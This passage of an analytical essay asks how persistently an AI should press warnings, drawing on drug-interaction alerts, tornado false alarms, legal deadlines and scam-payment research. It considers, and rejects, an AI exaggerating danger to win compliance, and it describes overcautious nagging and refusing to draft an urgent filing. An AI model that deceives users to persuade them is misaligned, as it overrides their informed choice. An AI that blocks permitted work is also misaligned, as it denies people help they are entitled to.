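An AI can read an unsuccessful warning the same way, as a sign that this user may not be open to persuasion. If q fell along this path, the AI in the earlier example would press four times instead of two, because repeating the warning in that example is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 6%. The stopping point depends heavily on how fast q falls, which developers would have to measure.

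Wang, Liu and Wang also prove that no score based on a task's own features can always identify which question the person should answer first. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If task C, which only the person can resolve, is also waiting, the person should answer B first, because the search for A's answer will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

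The result is a problem for an AI that judges each warning separately. Suppose the patient's list of tablets raises three concerns. A second request about the blood test takes attention that the patient might have given to the other two, so whether to make it depends on how serious those are. An expected-loss calculation can still account for this, but only if the burden of repeating a warning includes the attention it takes from the others.

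Another finding is that an agent with other work to do can do better by asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works. In the warfarin case, the AI could ask about the blood test and, in the same reply, draw up the timetable without the antibiotic. The patient would then have most of what they wanted before the question is settled.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, base confirmation on preserving people's power, meaning their ability to achieve whatever goals they might have, rather than on preventing losses. An AI with this aim has a reason to hesitate before an irreversible act, because obeying at once removes the person's chance to take the order back. It also has a reason to obey eventually, because a person whose orders never take effect has no power.

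In the model, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, but each order or reply to a request for confirmation has a fixed probability of being wrong. The AI commits in advance to obeying after a set number of confirmations. If the person fails to confirm at any point, the process starts again. Each step of delay reduces the value of achieving the person's goal by 1%.

When the person errs 10% of the time, the best policy is to ask for confirmation once. By the paper's formula, the discounted chance that the person gets what they wanted is 0.891 if the AI obeys immediately, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two. One confirmation catches most slips, and a second mainly adds delay and another chance to make a mistake. As the error rate increases, the best number of confirmations first rises and then falls. By the same formula, it is two at an error rate of 30% but only one at 48%,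 when the replies are barely better than chance.

This supports having an AI agent ask for confirmation once before, for example, sending a payment to an account number the user typed. It applies less to the warfarin patient, because the model covers slips, in which the person knows what they want and would probably answer correctly on a second try. A patient who doesn't know that the drugs interact will confirm the order every time, so the AI has to supply the missing information or ask for a specific fact instead.

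### Stakes, evidence and honesty

Philosophers of science use the term *inductive risk* for the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid it. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis outright, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

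Heather Douglas, who revived the argument around 2000, later distinguished two roles for values. They can help determine how much evidence is enough to act on a claim, but they can't serve as evidence for the claim itself. Believing that a drug is dangerous because the danger would be terrible is as much a mistake as believing that it is safe because one hopes so.

Under the stopping rule, getting the user to heed a warning does more good than harm when p, the chance of danger, is above D/(L + D). That threshold is about 2% for a permanent loss of 100, and about 29% for a harm that the patient can undo for 5. The chance of danger is 10% in both cases, so the AI should press in the first but not in the second. When the loss is permanent, the AI should also be more than 98% sure that the danger isn't real before telling the patient that there's no need to check.

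*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar threshold for whether a model should answer a question. In its scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point and a needless refusal loses 2. If a wrong answer loses 5, the model should answer when it is at least 50% sure, and if a wrong answer loses 50, that threshold rises to 94%.

Current models don't reliably behave this way. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and let them abstain for 0 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost everything. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which the researchers count as a second failure to respond to risk. On Douglas's distinction, however, the models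 were right to keep the same confidence, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be correct. They should have changed only their decisions. When the researchers applied the penalty's threshold to each model's stated confidence, every model scored better on a very hard set of questions, although all of them still lost points overall because they were overconfident.

Other evidence is a little more encouraging. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that one open model, Gemma 3 27B, abstained more often when it was less confident and responded to the confidence level researchers told it to require. But it gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in its confidence, in percentage points, offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the required level.

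Greater ability doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lei and colleagues compared 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 61% for the older GPT-5, but it declined only 62% of the unanswerable ones, down from 80%. Once the researchers weighted errors by their consequences, the newer model scored slightly lower. (Language models supplied most of the estimates of how bad each error would be, with people checking a sample.)

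Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner's argument about inductive risk in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. An AI can often do the same by telling the patient that there is perhaps a one-in-ten chance of a problem nobody has planned for, and letting the patient judge how much the risk matters. But the AI still has to decide whether to mention the danger, how prominently, and whether to bring it up again, and it can't make those choices from the probability alone.

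High stakes also create a temptation to exaggerate. Suppose a third repetition of the warning has a 3% chance of success and an expected gain of −0.25. If the AI falsely claimed to be almost certain of a bleed, the chance of success might rise to 10% and the expected gain to 0.32, so an AI following only the stopping rule would tell the lie.

A defender of expected loss can answer that the calculation left out the damage to trust. Nine times in ten the patient will turn out not to have been in danger, and may ignore the next warning. But often the patient never finds out, and then the calculation still favors exaggeration. It is safer to treat honesty as a limit on what the AI may say, whatever the result of the calculation. *Proactive Service Agents* treats permission this way. An agent may choose only among actions the user has authorized, however large the expected benefit of an unauthorized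 one.

The limit also protects the user's ability to decide. The figures for L and D are the AI's guesses about someone else's life. A patient in severe pain may lose much more from a delay than the AI supposes, and one who has already had a bleed may dread another more than most people would. They can weigh these things properly only if the AI gives them an honest probability.

So an AI may persist because the stakes are high, but it may not imply that the harm is more likely than it believes. It can tell the patient, "This is probably fine, and I'm asking again only because a serious bleed could be permanent." It shouldn't say that the combination will cause a bleed, or hint at it by dropping the "probably" once the patient objects. It may also describe plainly how bad the loss would be, but it may not exaggerate.

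### Stating a disagreement once

Some guidance for AI systems would have them stop sooner than the rule in the example. Forethought, a research organization concerned with the effects of advanced AI, published *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* in April 2026. The paper contains draft text for the kind of document that tells a model how to behave. It took a couple of days' work, and Forethought calls its conclusions very tentative. The draft tells an AI to be more willing to disagree when the stakes are high. It then says, "State your view, give your reason, and move on." If the user still wants help, the AI should give it, unless that would break its rules against causing harm.

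This resembles inductive risk in that high stakes lower the bar for speaking up, but in this draft they don't justify speaking up repeatedly. Forethought also tells the AI to consider how receptive the user is likely to be, which is roughly what q measures, and to ask whether the user would thank it for the intervention "either now or in hindsight." The second question is close to Dworkin's test of what a person would have agreed to in advance.

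Forethought's own examples are less strict than its rule. In one, a senior executive at OpenAI asks how to divide computing power among several teams. The AI first questions whether the executive should settle this in a single meeting. When the executive says there's no time for a longer process, the AI accepts that and recommends a meaningful increase for the team working on AI alignment. The executive dismisses that team's worries as science fiction and asks for help justifying a minimal allocation. Before helping, the AI points out that many experts take the risks seriously and asks whether the decision should give weight to their views. It presses the executive more than once, but says something new each time.

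The executive already has most of the relevant facts, and the dispute is largely about judgment. Once the AI has given its reasons, repeating them is unlikely to change anything, and under the stopping rule it would also stop quickly. The warfarin patient's case differs because one fact could settle the matter, and the patient may be able to supply it in a few words. An AI can state its view once, as Forethought advises, and still ask whether the clinic has booked a blood test.

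## The objection that warnings pressed too often stop working

The stopping rule applies within one conversation, but people also remember warnings from earlier ones. If most of those proved needless, they may skim past the next warning, which hospital researchers call *alert fatigue*. An AI that pressed hard whenever a harm was irreversible could cause this, and its users would then miss the warning about warfarin along with all the others.

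### How irreversible harm comes to cover everything

Almost any advice can lead to a harm that nobody can undo. The raw flour in a cookie recipe occasionally carries bacteria that cause permanent kidney damage, a few people who take up running have heart attacks, and someone who sends a resignation letter may never get the job back. An AI asked for help with any of these could give a truthful warning, and if the user replied "It's fine," it could note that the harm is permanent and that the user hasn't ruled it out. Sunstein complained that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything. A rule that an AI should be firm about irreversible harm wouldn't forbid anything, but an AI following it could end up nagging users about every request.

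On the expected-loss view, the flour warning isn't justified because the danger is so unlikely. That is right in principle, but very small probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose a permanent injury is 100,000 times as bad as having to read one more warning, and the user would heed the warning. Repeating it is then well worthwhile if the chance of injury is 1 in 10,000, but not if it is 1 in a million. An AI can rarely tell which of these chances is closer to the truth. It also has a reason to guess high, since people will blame it for a death it didn't warn about but will hardly notice one more needless sentence.

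The objection therefore rests on two predictions, that AI systems will come to press more of their warnings hard, and that people will then stop listening. Hospitals and weather services have tested the second prediction for decades, and the results are more mixed than the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

### Eleven false alarms for every real danger

When danger is rare, most warnings will be false alarms, even if the warner is fairly accurate. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI about their tablets, and 10 of them are in real danger. The AI catches 90% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It correctly warns 9 people and needlessly warns 99, so only one in twelve of its 108 warnings is right. The false alarms outnumber the correct warnings because there are 99 safe people for every one in danger.

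In the pharmacist example, calling was worthwhile whenever the chance of danger was above 1 in 88. A chance of 1 in 12 is higher than that, so all 108 people should make the call. The fact that most warnings are wrong is therefore not by itself a reason to stop giving them.

The table compares this example with two others. In the second row, the same AI looks for a danger that affects only one person in 1,000. In the third, a stricter AI catches only 70% of the dangerous cases but wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

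| Warner | People in danger per 1,000 | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |
| Original, rarer danger | 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |
| Stricter | 10 | 7 | 9.9 | 41% |

When the danger is rarer, only about one warning in 112 is right, which is too few to justify a call to the pharmacist even though the harm is just as permanent. The share of warnings that are right falls in the same way when an AI becomes as firm about cookie dough as it is about warfarin.

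Of 10 people in danger, the stricter warner misses three and the original misses one. If everyone heeds every warning, the original protects more people. But if people have grown tired of the original and heed only a fifth of its warnings, it protects an average of 1.8 of the 10, while a stricter warner whose users heed four-fifths of its warnings protects 5.6. On these invented figures, the original does better only if people heed more than about 62% of its warnings.

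The stopping rule can count the effect on later warnings as part of the burden of each repetition. In the earlier example, a second repetition had an expected gain of 0.32. Nobody has measured how much repetition weakens a chatbot's later warnings, but suppose the second repetition makes the user half a percentage point less likely to heed a later warning that would save them 88. That is an expected loss of 0.44, so the AI should now stop after one repetition.

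### A hard stop for warfarin and the antibiotic

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a very firm warning about the two drugs that the warfarin patient is taking. In August 2006 they randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia to two groups. In one group, an order that would combine the drugs triggered a "nearly hard stop," which, according to Penn Medicine, blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The other group continued to rely on a pharmacist to intervene.

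The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 hard-stop alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 alerts (13.5%) under the usual arrangement. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received urgent treatment in time. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. None of them came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that withholding it from the other group would be unethical.

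The first result gives some support to firmer warnings. Clinicians who would have ignored an ordinary alert changed their orders when the alert was hard to bypass, so a person who ignores one warning can still be persuaded. Strom also calls this drug pair one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter," so it is among the best candidates for a hard stop in prescribing.

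That also makes the four delays more troubling. If a hard stop on such a well-chosen drug pair kept treatment from people who needed it, a hard stop on a less certain danger would probably do more harm. Some of the clinicians who overrode the alert were presumably right to do so. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), the editorial published with the trial described the delays as a vivid example of the unintended effects that have slowed the adoption of electronic prescribing.

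The trial didn't count bleeds, so any estimate of the balance between benefit and harm is a guess. The hard stop led clinicians to drop about 85 more orders than the usual arrangement did. If 1% of those patients would otherwise have had a serious bleed, it prevented slightly less than one, and 1% looks high compared with the Ontario figures. One bleed in the brain is worse than four harmless delays. But the delays were harmless partly by luck, since a patient who goes without warfarin can have a stroke, which may be just as permanent.

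The trial also provides little evidence about alert fatigue. It blocked one pair of drugs for six months, and the two groups together received 342 alerts from 8,826 prescriptions. Nobody knows whether clinicians would have responded as well if fifty pairs had triggered hard stops.

### An alert that only asks for a response

The same team tried a gentler method on a different combination, warfarin with anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010). One group of clinicians saw a customized alert that they had to answer but didn't block the order. The other group saw the ordinary commercial alert, which required no answer. The trial involved 1,963 clinicians and ran for more than sixteen months.

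Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the customized alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the ordinary ones (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customized alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The researchers found no benefit from requiring a response, but the trial was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

The two trials aren't directly comparable, because the drugs and the ordinary practice differed. Still, they suggest that making a warning firmer doesn't steadily make it more effective. An alert that people can dismiss with a quick acknowledgment may work no better than one they can ignore, and the same is probably true of an AI that only asks "Are you sure?"

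### Most overrides are not proof of fatigue

Clinicians still override most drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, report a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%. It also found that the rate stayed high even after hospitals substantially reduced the number of alerts.

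A clinician who overrides a needless alert has done the right thing, so figures like these are not enough to establish alert fatigue, though people often cite them as evidence of it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides, many of which had experts judge the overrides from the records. For drug interactions, the share of overrides that the experts considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Experts within a study usually agreed, so most of that range probably comes from differences between the hospitals, the alerts and the standards that each study applied.

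*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and sampled 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Even in this group, reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, but the rest exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts don't show whether they were paying attention. According to Poly and colleagues, the most common are "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before." The first is no more informative than the warfarin patient's "the doctor knows." O'Sullivan and colleagues say that such reasons reveal little about alert fatigue, and that researchers have no standard definition of it.

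There is better evidence that some of the ignored warnings mattered. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at what happened after inappropriate overrides, and all five reported more harm from drugs.

Researchers disagree about how much good the alerts do overall. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all found that alerts improved prescribing. Most of those that measured patient outcomes also found a benefit, although in one study surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged doctors to shorten antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

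Melissa Baysari, who studies digital health at the University of Sydney, is much less impressed. Baysari's team compared five Australian hospitals, some with drug-interaction alerts switched on and some without. Baysari tells Australian Pharmacist in *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that the alerts reduced neither the number of clinically relevant interactions nor the harm to patients. The review of 69 studies also covered alerts about doses, laboratory results and existing illnesses, which may explain part of the difference. Switching on every interaction alert at once is also a crude way to warn people.

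Baysari theorizes that overriding alerts becomes a habit that helps clinicians get through a busy day. In the article's example, a clinician sees twelve alerts, only one of them critical, and probably misses that one.

### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

If needless alerts cause people to ignore the important ones, removing them should help. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore tried this in January 2014. Its system graded drug interactions as mild, intermediate or severe, and showed clinicians alerts for the last two. The hospital switched off the intermediate alerts, and *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before with the five months after. The table covers orders that raised a single alert, where the researchers could be sure which alert the clinician was responding to.

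| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled but stayed very low. The researchers couldn't separate intermediate from severe alerts in the earlier period, so clinicians may have accepted severe alerts at the higher rate all along, in which case their attention hadn't improved. The hospital had hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to the other kinds of alert, but they didn't. The number of accepted interaction alerts fell from 398 to 175. If even a few of the lost acceptances would have prevented harm, showing fewer alerts left some patients worse off.

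This counts against a simple version of the fatigue theory, and the earlier research the Bayview study reviews was just as inconsistent. Two hospitals that cut their alerts saw no change in the share that clinicians accepted, and other researchers found no link between how many alerts clinicians received and how many they accepted. Clinicians may need more than five months to lose a habit they formed over years. Bayview's alerts were also poorly designed. They appeared only when the clinician tried to sign all the orders, and the clinician had to click "Details" to see which drugs were involved.

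A larger and better-designed trial had a more encouraging result. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, limited alerts in nine Dutch intensive care units to drug combinations that were high-risk in that setting. They introduced the change in the units in random order and compared each unit's patients before and after it. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a panel of intensive care doctors and pharmacists had judged only 62% of the potential interaction alerts clinically relevant. Among 9,887 patients, the adjusted rate of high-risk combinations fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

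Bakker and colleagues measured the drugs patients actually received, which is more informative than how often doctors clicked "accept." But four of the nine units had shown no interaction alerts before the trial, so some of the improvement may have come from adding good alerts rather than removing bad ones.

### Tornado warnings

Prescribing software interrupts people many times a day. Tornado warnings are much rarer and tell people to take shelter immediately, but about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). The rate varies by place, so researchers can compare how people respond in different places.

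Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's intensity and the length of the warning. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) cites a 29% to 40% increase in casualties from their work.

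Trainor and colleagues asked people, within a month of each event, what they had done when they heard the warning, which casualty figures don't show. In the study's regression, a county false alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking protective action. Yet people seemed unaware of the rate. Nearly 65% of them rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. How common people *believed* false alarms to be didn't predict whether they acted. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the effect, and if it is real, it doesn't happen because people keep track of false alarms and lose patience.

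Lim and colleagues found no such effect when they surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States in 2016. Neither the actual false alarm rate in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether the person took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. The lack of effect may be because false alarm rates differed little between counties. The average participant lived in a county where about 87% of tornado warnings had been false, and about 30% of participants lived where all of them had been.

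The weather research therefore supports a modest effect at most, and suggests a way to reduce it. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, who found that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings of snow and ice that included a probability. Lim and colleagues note that in the same research, lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly change compliance. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), however, says that people take less action over time on hazards with many false alarms, though it also recommends openness as a way to limit skepticism.

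Giving a probability probably helps because a false alarm doesn't prove it wrong. An AI that says the two drugs will cause a bleed is mistaken if nothing happens, and the user will know it. But if it says there is perhaps a one-in-twelve chance of an unplanned danger, the user has already been told that probably nothing will happen. So the honesty that the stopping rule needed as an outside limit may also help keep later warnings credible.

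A chatbot that adds a caution to every recipe is more like prescribing software than a tornado siren, so the hospital evidence is probably the better guide to how people will treat its warnings. If it pressed a warning only twice a year, people would be more likely to take it seriously.

### Keeping a short list short

Defenders of firm warnings can reply that the AI should reserve them for a short list of grave harms. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialty hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of firmness, because the levels covered different kinds of problem and a mandatory alert presumably leaves the doctor little choice. But mandatory alerts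 made up less than 3% of the total, which shows that a hospital can confine its firmest alerts to a small share of cases. Keeping them rare may also make clinicians more willing to accept them. In a review of hard stops that TechTarget describes, one study reported that clinicians accepted them well, probably because they appeared so seldom.

An AI's list of cases that call for a stronger warning will stay short only if it names situations rather than outcomes. "Anything that could kill the user" covers the running advice, the cookie recipe and most of medicine. "Warfarin with this antibiotic, when nobody has arranged a blood test" covers very few cases, and the user can rule it out by answering one question. Prescribing software often can't rule out a case this way, so it keeps warning about combinations that a patient has taken safely for years.

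Even a list of specific situations tends to grow. Each new entry looks reasonable because it might save someone and adds only one more alert, while the damage from clutter is spread over all the other entries. Fear of blame also keeps alerts in place. Baysari's team struggled to find hospitals willing to leave their interaction alerts off, because everyone assumed the alerts were a safety net. Baysari also argues that adding alerts moves responsibility from the hospital to the clinician, who is at fault if one goes unread. The Bayview researchers note that hospitals may fear legal trouble if they switch alerts off. AI companies that fear lawsuits have the same reason to keep their warnings.

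Expert judgment alone won't keep the list of alerts short, because the experts disagree. The Bayview researchers cite a study in which an alert's official severity had no correlation with how many clinicians thought it was safe to remove. They want broadly accepted recommendations about which alerts are critical, so that each hospital doesn't have to decide alone.

Some organizations have found partial remedies. PDL, an Australian body to which pharmacists report incidents, bases its pop-ups on mistakes that members have reported and on medicines with especially serious consequences. A PDL officer told Australian Pharmacist that its warnings are "not theoretical." An AI following that standard would not warn about the cookie recipe unless people were being hurt in numbers that a warning could reduce. It would also not warn about a new danger that hasn't yet injured anyone, so it needs some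 way to include dangers with a known mechanism, as Resnik's version of precaution allows.

Removing entries is as important as restricting new ones. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* advises hospitals to keep reviewing alerts that clinicians often override, let staff report useless ones, and consider removing or demoting them. AI developers could do the same with the warnings that users most often dismiss. If they relied on dismissals alone, though, they would delete the warfarin warning, which clinicians under the usual arrangement passed over more than 86% of the time. They would also need to check a sample of dismissed warnings to see how many were right, as the reviewers of hospital overrides did. A fixed limit on the number of entries would also help, since anyone who wanted to add one would have to say which existing entry mattered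 less.

A warning on the list doesn't have to be a hard stop. After the Philadelphia trial ended, when a clinician ordered both drugs, a pharmacist called and the two worked out whether to change the prescription. That usual arrangement had done poorly by the trial's ten-minute measure, but a pharmacist who calls half an hour later can still get the order changed, and can also learn that a patient needs both drugs right away.

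## When waiting causes the loss: legal deadlines, payments and urgent treatment

A pharmacist who calls half an hour after an order can usually still prevent the harm, because little changes in half an hour. The arguments from option value, Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm and Dworkin's waiting period all depend on delay being safe in this way. But on the expected-loss view, waiting is another choice with its own losses. An AI that treats delay as the cautious course will give bad advice whenever the option expires while the person is still deciding.

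To judge whether delay is safe, the AI has to ask what the person would lose by acting, what they would lose by waiting, and what they could learn in the meantime. The answers differ greatly for legal deadlines, payments and urgent treatment.

### The wrong date from a judge

Keith Bowles was serving fifteen years to life in Ohio for murder. A federal district court rejected his petition for habeas corpus, which challenges the legality of a person's imprisonment, and he missed the thirty-day deadline to appeal. In December 2003 he asked the court to reopen the period for appeal. The judge did so on February 10, 2004, and gave him until February 27. His lawyer filed the appeal on February 26. But federal law lets a judge reopen the period for only fourteen days, which had ended on February 24. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the US Supreme Court held, five to four, that the appeals court had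 no power to hear the case, even though Bowles had relied on a judge's order.

Suppose the lawyer had asked an AI for help with the notice on February 23, and the AI had warned that it might be due the next day. The lawyer could have replied that the judge had set February 27, which is much better evidence than "the doctor knows." The AI couldn't have been certain the judge was wrong. The fourteen days run from the day the court enters the order in its records, which may be later than the day the judge signs it. The court had entered an earlier judgment in the same case eighteen days after its date. If it had entered the February order three days late, the judge's deadline would have been correct.

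So the lawyer's objection should lower the AI's confidence but hardly change how firmly it warns. Deadlines for later documents run from the notice of appeal, so filing on February 24 instead of February 26 would have left two fewer days to prepare them, while waiting put the whole appeal at risk. With invented figures, if the appeal is worth 100 and the two days are worth 0.5, filing early is better whenever there is more than a 0.5% chance that the earlier date is right. A call to the courthouse might have settled the question, but there was no reason to delay filing until someone answered.

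The AI should draft the notice immediately and say plainly that the lawyer should file it by February 24. If it tried to be firm by refusing to draft the notice until the lawyer had confirmed the date, it could make the appeal late.

### Deadlines that courts can extend

The majority distinguished deadlines that Congress sets by statute from those that courts set in their own rules. It treated the statutory time limit for a civil appeal as *jurisdictional*, meaning that a court can't hear a late appeal however good the excuse, even if the other side doesn't object. Courts have more freedom with their own rules. As SCOTUSblog explained, the justices had held in 2004 that the court-written time limits in the federal bankruptcy rules were not jurisdictional.

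A statute can also provide for extensions. The one that governed Bowles's appeal lets a district court allow more time for "excusable neglect or good cause" and reopen the period for some people who weren't told about the judgment in time. Statutes of limitations, which set deadlines for bringing a claim, usually work as a defense that the defendant has to raise. The four dissenting justices thought that Bowles's deadline resembled these and that the courts could make an exception for him. Since the justices split five to four on whether the deadline was absolute, a chatbot shouldn't rely on its own classification of a deadline.

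It is safer to treat a deadline as fixed until it passes, and as possibly extendable afterward. The majority opinion in Bowles v. Russell mentions Ryan Heath Dickson, whose petition the Supreme Court's clerk refused because it was one day late. The state executed him about four months later, and no justice had seen the petition.

Wrongly telling someone that it is too late can do just as much damage. By December 2003, Bowles's thirty days were over, and an AI would have been right to tell him so. But if it had added that nothing could be done, he might never have asked the court to reopen the period. That request had its own deadline, at most 180 days after the judgment, and someone who wrongly believes it is too late may let the remaining time run out. The mistake is also hard to discover, because someone who gives up never gets a court's ruling on whether a late filing counts, and will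 probably never find out that they still had a chance. An AI that believes a deadline has passed should say so, then press the user to ask the court or a lawyer that day about an extension.

Someone who hasn't decided whether to pursue a case can make a *protective filing*, which meets the deadline and leaves the decision for later. A notice of appeal is easy to file, as Justice Souter remarks in the dissent, and the person can usually withdraw it. The landowner in the economists' example kept both choices open by doing nothing, but a person facing a deadline has to file before it passes to keep both open. Filing has drawbacks, such as fees, further deadlines and perhaps a less cooperative opponent. The two sides can sometimes agree in writing to suspend a statute of limitations instead, but they can't agree to extend a jurisdictional deadline.

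### Payments that can and can't be recovered

Delaying a suspicious payment is usually safer than sending it, and how much safer depends on the payment method. If a shopper pays by card and the goods never arrive, the card issuer can often reverse the charge weeks later. A bank transfer may arrive within seconds, and a fraudster can then move the money through other people's accounts. No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so the victim usually gets the money back only if the recipient returns it.

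British law has made many bank transfers more reversible. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims of *authorised push payment* fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a transfer. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the sending and receiving banks share the loss equally, up to £85,000 per claim. They may deduct up to £100, and may refuse customers who took too little care, for instance by ignoring a relevant warning.

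The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first eighteen months, victims recovered 88% of the money lost in scams the rules cover. It saw no sign that the prospect of a refund had made people significantly less cautious, and banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But the rules don't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or, generally, transfers between a person's own accounts. On Frontier's broader measure, which mostly includes such losses, banks reimbursed 65% of the money, up from 54% before the rules. The rate at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%.

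An AI should account for this when it estimates the loss in the stopping rule. A British user who sends £2,000 to a fraudulent seller's bank account will probably get most of it back. If the user first moves the money to a cryptocurrency exchange, the rules don't require a refund, and the next transfer may be final. The AI should therefore press hardest before the user moves the money to the exchange, although that step can look harmless because the money may still be in the user's name.

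A refund doesn't undo all the harm. The fraudster may keep the money while the banks bear the loss. Frontier cites a survey in which 85% of victims reported long-term effects.

Once a user has paid a fraudster, the danger is in waiting to report it. PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) finds that recovery rates are 22 percentage points higher for victims who report to their bank than for those who report elsewhere. This may be partly because people go to the bank when their money is easier to recover. Even so, if the user says "I'll deal with it on Monday", the AI should firmly warn them to call the bank now.

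### Up to four days to find out

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) also allows British banks to hold a transfer if, by the end of the next business day, they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. A bank can hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, but only for as long as it needs to question the customer or someone else who might know more. It must also tell the customer why it has delayed the payment and what information it needs.

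This is close to a legal version of the option value argument, because the bank may delay only while there is something to find out. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) adds that an unusual payment isn't necessarily a suspicious one. An AI could sensibly adopt both limits. A user's first large transfer to a builder is a reason to ask a question, but not to keep objecting once the user gives a good answer.

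Banks can also refuse a payment, but some respondents to the authority's consultation pointed out that a customer who trusts the fraudster may then send the money through another provider. An AI that simply declines to help with a transfer has the same problem. The authority made clear that a bank that delays a payment may use the time to try to talk the customer out of making it.

### What scam warnings change

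*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested different warnings and buttons in a simulated banking app. Nearly 9,000 British adults each completed three payment tasks: a bill for a new kitchen, a laptop from an online seller and an overdue tax demand. One of the three was fraudulent, and participants had an incentive to avoid it and make the other two payments.

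| Version of the app | Participants who paid the fraudster | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings, plus prominent buttons to cancel or postpone | 10% | about 43% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments | no significant change | about 65% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments, plus the buttons | 4% | 50% |

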